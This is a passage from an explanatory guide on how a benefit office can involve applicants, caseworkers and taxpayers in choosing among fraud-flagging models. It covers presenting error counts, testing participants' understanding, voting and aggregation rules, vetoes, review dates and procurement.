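A false positive rate of 15% means little to most people. If the office handles 10,000 applications a year and each investigation takes four hours, Model A would flag 450 blameless applicants for investigation, taking 1,800 hours, and miss 300 applications that needed review. Model C would flag 900 blameless applicants, taking 3,600 hours, and miss 200 applications. Model B would flag 1,350, taking 5,400 hours, and miss 150. The office should show the same figures for its present process, so that people can tell whether any of the models is an improvement. It should also break all the figures down by group.

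Interactive tools can help involve stakeholders. *A design approach towards participatory machine learning* describes a prototype that Noothout and van Kemenade built in nine days with a researcher at Delft University of Technology. It is based on a hypothetical scenario in which Amsterdam's camera cars, which already look for parking violations, also spot rubbish left on the street. The software scores each suspected piece of rubbish, and people move a slider to set the threshold for reporting it.

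When someone moves the slider, the display updates the numbers of right and wrong reports and the workload for the staff who check them. Maps compare three neighbourhoods, because a setting that works well in one can work badly in another. People can also look at the individual photographs. Noothout and van Kemenade intended the tool for a small group around a tablet, with a facilitator. When they wrote, they had tried it with only a few people and a field study was still under way, so nobody yet knows whether it helps groups make better decisions.

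A printed sheet costs less and shows everyone the same thing. A slider better shows how much changing a threshold can alter a model's behaviour. The office could hand out the sheet and use the slider to answer questions in the meeting.

Explanations for applicants need more care than those for staff. Yurrita and colleagues matched each of the four groups with existing ways of explaining a system. For the people being scored, they advise keeping presentations simple and giving instructions throughout the session. They found many fairness tools for developers and auditors but few that explain fairness to the people being scored. They illustrated their matches with a made-up life insurance case but had not tested the matches with users.

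The count of misses may be unreliable. In the rubbish prototype, somebody had already established the right answer for every detection. Unless the benefit office's staff have checked a random sample of unflagged applications, the "30 of 100" on the sheet is a guess, and the office should label it as one.

### Step 5: test understanding

The easiest way to check whether participants understand is to let them say when they are confused, as Simson and colleagues did. This is a weak check, since someone who has misread a question may still feel sure of the answer. Simson and colleagues also rewrote their descriptions several times and ran a small pilot first, but they could not include detailed comprehension tests because they did not pay participants.

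The organiser can check members' understanding better when the panel meets in person. One way is to ask each member, "Of the 900 applicants with nothing wrong, how many would Model B flag?" Another is to ask members to explain a model to the person next to them. If three of eleven members think that Model B flags 15% of all applications, when it flags 22%, the sheet needs rewriting.

The office should use the quiz results to improve the explanation, never to exclude people. A panel limited to people who passed would over-represent the well educated, and most of those who failed would probably have understood a clearer sheet.

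Some misunderstandings become clear only later, when people's choices do not match the reasons they give. If a member says that sparing innocent people matters most but ranks Model B first, even though another model spares more of them, the facilitator should ask whether the member misread the table or has a reason they have not yet mentioned.

### Step 6: ask what people prefer

Ranking the three models is quick, and it lets people consider anything, including things the organisers forgot to measure. But the ranking applies only to these three models. If the specialists retrain Model C next year and its errors change, the ballots are little help in judging the new version.

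Weights last longer because, if the office knows that applicants typically put r at 3 and taxpayers at 10, it can apply those values to any later candidate model. It can ask people for r directly or, if there is more time, infer it from repeated choices, as in the discrete choice experiments. However, weights don't reflect any consideration that the organisers left out of the formula.

Discussion brings out reasons and can change minds, but it is slow, and a confident speaker can sway the whole group. Simson and colleagues suggest combining methods by having a small group work out in depth which decisions matter, then sending a questionnaire to many more people. A panel can do something similar by itself if members rank the models in private, discuss them, and rank them again in private. The office keeps both sets of ballots, which show how many people changed their minds and in which direction.

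People should be free to skip a question. If many do, the organisers have probably asked something people do not care about or cannot answer. The organisers should also vary the order of the models, because people in a hurry tend to pick the first one.

### Step 7: combine the answers with a rule fixed beforehand

Suppose the panel has eleven members. Five want the office to hold as little information about people as possible, so they rank the models from fewest facts used to most, which gives the order A, B, C. Four think a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives B, C, A. The other two think a miss is five times as bad, which gives C, A, B.

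| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices | A 5, B 4, C 2 | A |
| Borda: 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second, 0 for a third | A 12, B 13, C 8 | B |
| Majority in each pair | A beats B 7–4, B beats C 9–2, C beats A 6–5 | None |

The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever model the office adopts, most of the panel would have preferred a particular other one. This happens even though no one has made a mistake and each member's ranking is consistent.

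A chair who puts the models to the vote two at a time can exploit this. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with C and A makes B the final winner. The model left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who has seen the ballots can produce any of the three results and call it a majority decision. The office must therefore announce the rule, and the order of any votes, before people fill in their ballots. Simson and colleagues also recommend committing to a method ahead of time and telling participants what it is, because this gives participants more power.

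The shortlist also has to stay fixed, because removing even the model that came last can change the winner. If the office withdraws last-placed Model C after the vote, perhaps because a supplier has raised its price, and recounts the same ballots under the Borda rule, A now beats B by 7 points to 4.

Announcing the rule does not stop people from voting tactically. Under the Borda rule, if two of the five members who want Model A falsely rank B last, B drops to 11 points, C rises to 10 and A wins with 12. If all five do it, C, the model they like least, wins with 13. Misreporting their views is therefore a risk for people who do not know how the others will vote.

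The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions at once. Bachmann and colleagues recommend judging methods by conditions of this kind. One is that an option must not win if everybody prefers another one to it. Another, called participation, is that nobody should get a worse result by voting than by abstaining, and run-off elections sometimes violate it. Bachmann and colleagues also question whether every person's vote should always count equally, because a system may affect some people far more than others.

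For a small panel, a sensible default is to choose the model that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote or, if there is none, the one with the most Borda points. In the example, Model B wins on Borda points, 13 to 12. The office should publish the whole count because such a narrow margin is not a clear mandate, and another hour of discussion might be more useful than the tie-break.

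### Combining numbers instead of rankings

The circle appeared because the panel was judging by two standards. If every member had considered only r, they would all have ranked Model C first or second. Preferences that line up like this cannot produce a circle, and the model that suits the median member wins every pairwise vote. When people agree on what matters but not on how much it matters, the office can ask each of them for a number and take the median.

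Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median to set limits because exaggerated answers have little effect on it. Suppose each of the eleven members names the largest share of blameless applicants that a model may flag, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 12 and 15%. The median is 6% and the mean is about 7.3%. If the member who wanted 15% says 100% instead, the mean rises to 15% but the median stays at 6%.

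They suggest choosing which metrics should have limits with voting methods that elect several winners at once, so that a minority can get the metric it cares about onto the list. They know of no research on choosing the metrics and the limits together. Taking the median for each limit separately can produce a set of limits that no model meets. For example, a limit of 6% on false positives leaves only Model A, and a limit of 25% on misses rules it out.

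Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, go further and combine everyone's degree of satisfaction. For each case, a prediction model estimates the probability P(o | a) of every outcome o if the organisation takes action a. Stakeholder i gives each combination of action and outcome a value qᵢ(a, o) between 0 and 1. The expected value of an action to that stakeholder is

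uᵢ(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × qᵢ(a, o),

and a compromise function Φ selects

the action a with the highest Φ(u₁(a), u₂(a), …, uₙ(a)).

Φ can take many forms. Maximin uses the lowest value, so it protects whoever is worst off. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies together the stakeholders' gains compared with having no agreement. Vineis and colleagues designed the method to choose actions, such as granting or refusing a loan, using an existing model. An office could use it to choose a model by letting *a* stand for a model instead of an action and asking each group how satisfied it would be with each one. If having no model is worth 0 to every group, the results might look like this.

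| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Caseworkers | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Taxpayers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Lowest (maximin) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product (Nash) | 0.168 | 0.108 | 0.180 |

Model A ranks first on the average, and model C ranks first on the other two. Choosing Φ is therefore another value judgement. The numbers are also less exact than they look, because one group's 0.6 may not mean the same as another's.

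Vineis and colleagues do not fix Φ in advance. They score every decision strategy D, including each compromise function, on several metrics:

S(D) = w₁P̃₁(D) + w₂P̃₂(D) + … + w_zP̃_z(D),

where the weights w add up to 1, and P̃ is a strategy's result on a metric, rescaled so that the worst strategy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The strategy with the highest S wins. Whoever sets the weights has a great deal of power, and the framework leaves them to its user.

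The rescaling can also mislead. Suppose the office applies the same formula to its three models, with equal weights on misses and false alarms. A and B each score 0.5, and C scores highest at about 0.58. Then someone adds a poor Model D, which misses 30 applications and wrongly flags 405. D stretches the scale for false alarms, so the difference between 45 and 135 false alarms counts for less, and B now beats C by 0.875 to 0.77. Equal weights implied an r of 6 before D was added and 24 afterwards. The office can avoid this by removing bad models first, or by asking people for r and not rescaling.

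The tests of the framework used real loan records and data from a trial of home visits to infants, but no real stakeholders. The researchers themselves wrote the preferences of the bank, the applicant and the regulator, then added random noise. In the loan test, strategies based only on prediction tended to be more accurate but did worse on equal treatment of groups. The tests show that the calculation works and that the choice of strategy matters, but they cannot show that an actual bank and its applicants would accept the compromise, particularly as the method assumes that everyone states their preferences honestly.

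### Step 8: decide, explain and set a review date

The office should publish the full count, its decision and who made it. If the decision departs from the panel's choice, the office should also publish reasons specific enough for someone to dispute. For example, "Model B would need four more investigators, and the budget allows for one" is better than "operational considerations".

The models now need checking against any limits set in the first step, and the result may be unclear. Suppose the panel said that a model may flag at most 10% of blameless applicants. Model C flagged 90 of 900 in the test, which is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 12%. Bachmann and colleagues expect such doubts and say that the stakeholders may have to decide whether a system has met a requirement. The office could avoid this dispute by agreeing beforehand that the top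 of the range, not just the measured rate, must be below the limit.

A review date matters because applicants, staff and models all change. Six months might be enough to see whether the errors match those found in the test. The panel could also agree to hold the review early if, for example, the system wrongly flags more than 12% of blameless applicants in any month. Simson and colleagues suggest repeating the consultation after a system is in use, so that people can respond to what it has done.

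An outsider can judge the consultation using the rubric from Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, which has a row for stakeholder engagement at each stage of development.

| Level | Engagement by the team |
|---|---|
| Lagging | Engaged none of the relevant stakeholders |
| Basic | Engaged some and used some of their feedback |
| Intermediate | Engaged most, used most of their useful input and gave most of them a way to comment later |
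| Industry-leading | Engaged representatives of every group, each as far as an agreed table of responsibilities required, with easy ways for all to comment later |

The table of responsibilities lists the groups down the side and the stages of development across the top, and each cell records how much responsibility a group has at that stage. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues left the cells blank because the right entries depend on the system. An office could therefore write "informed" beside applicants in every column, do no more than inform them, and claim the top grade. An assessor should read the table before the grade and also ask the office to name one thing the panel changed.

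The evidence for the rubric is encouraging but limited. Six experts in auditing or governance thought that people in their field could learn it easily, and the two pilots found real problems. But the pilots relied on interviews and did not examine the models' data or performance, and nobody has yet studied whether organisations improve after an assessment. One expert could not imagine any organisation volunteering for an outside assessment of this kind.

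### When a lighter process is enough

Following all eight steps for every model would exhaust the participants. No vote is needed if one candidate is better at everything people care about. If the candidates differ only in the errors they make, a few quick questions to applicants, caseworkers and taxpayers may show that all their values of r favour the same model. The office can then adopt that model and explain why.

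A lighter process suits systems that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as software that sorts incoming post. The staff who will use it could try two versions for a week and report back. The office should still ask whether a mistake could hurt someone outside it, because a lost letter can cost an applicant a month's rent.

Simson and colleagues think that following even part of their workflow can help, since listing the decisions makes developers reflect on them. If an office has time for only two steps, it should probably list the decisions that are still open and express the models' results as numbers of people. Both steps take little effort, and publishing the numbers lets others object.

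### When a veto is warranted

A majority can choose a model whose harm falls mainly on a few people. Simson and colleagues warn that majority votes can reinforce existing imbalances of power, and they suggest that the public rule out options and developers choose among the rest. This is easier for people because they only need to recognise what they cannot accept, and the experiments suggest that they are better at avoiding the worst model than at finding the best.

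A veto is most clearly justified when a model can do serious harm, the people it scores cannot opt out, and they are too few to win a vote. All three conditions may hold for a model used in welfare investigations. A veto would be excessive for a system that recommends library books.

If every member could veto any model, one person could block them all. Bachmann and colleagues mention a more measured idea, the proportional veto core, which lets a group block roughly the same share of the options as its share of the votes. In the standard definition, k people out of n can together block

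⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

of m options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With eleven people and three models, any four can block one model. The five who rank C last block C, the four who rank A last block A, and Model B survives.

The two members who rank B last cannot block any model. If they are the only ones on the panel who have been through a needless investigation, a proportional veto does not protect the people it should protect most. The office could then give the most exposed group its own veto, whatever the group's size. It would also have to say what happens after a veto. If every model is blocked, the office goes back to its old process, which may treat people no better, as Amsterdam found.

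### When the office buys the model

An office that is buying a product can follow most of the same steps, but it has to start before it signs a contract. The shortlist consists of products, and the minimum standards go into the invitation to suppliers. The most important standard is that the supplier lets the office run the product on the office's own past cases, with results broken down by group, because the supplier's published accuracy was measured on other people's records and may not apply to this city. If a supplier refuses, the office can treat the product as having failed.

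Experts interviewed by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues wanted the rubric changed for bought-in models, for example by skipping or replacing some stages and adding a role for "integrators", who fit another company's model into an organisation's work. In a benefit office, integrators may set the threshold, so they should take part when the panel discusses false alarms.

Suppliers also update their products, and an update can change who gets flagged without any decision by the office. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance and let the office test them. If the errors change substantially, the panel should meet again before the review date. The contract should also let the office leave without a heavy penalty, because "none of these" is not a real option for a buyer who has already paid for five years.
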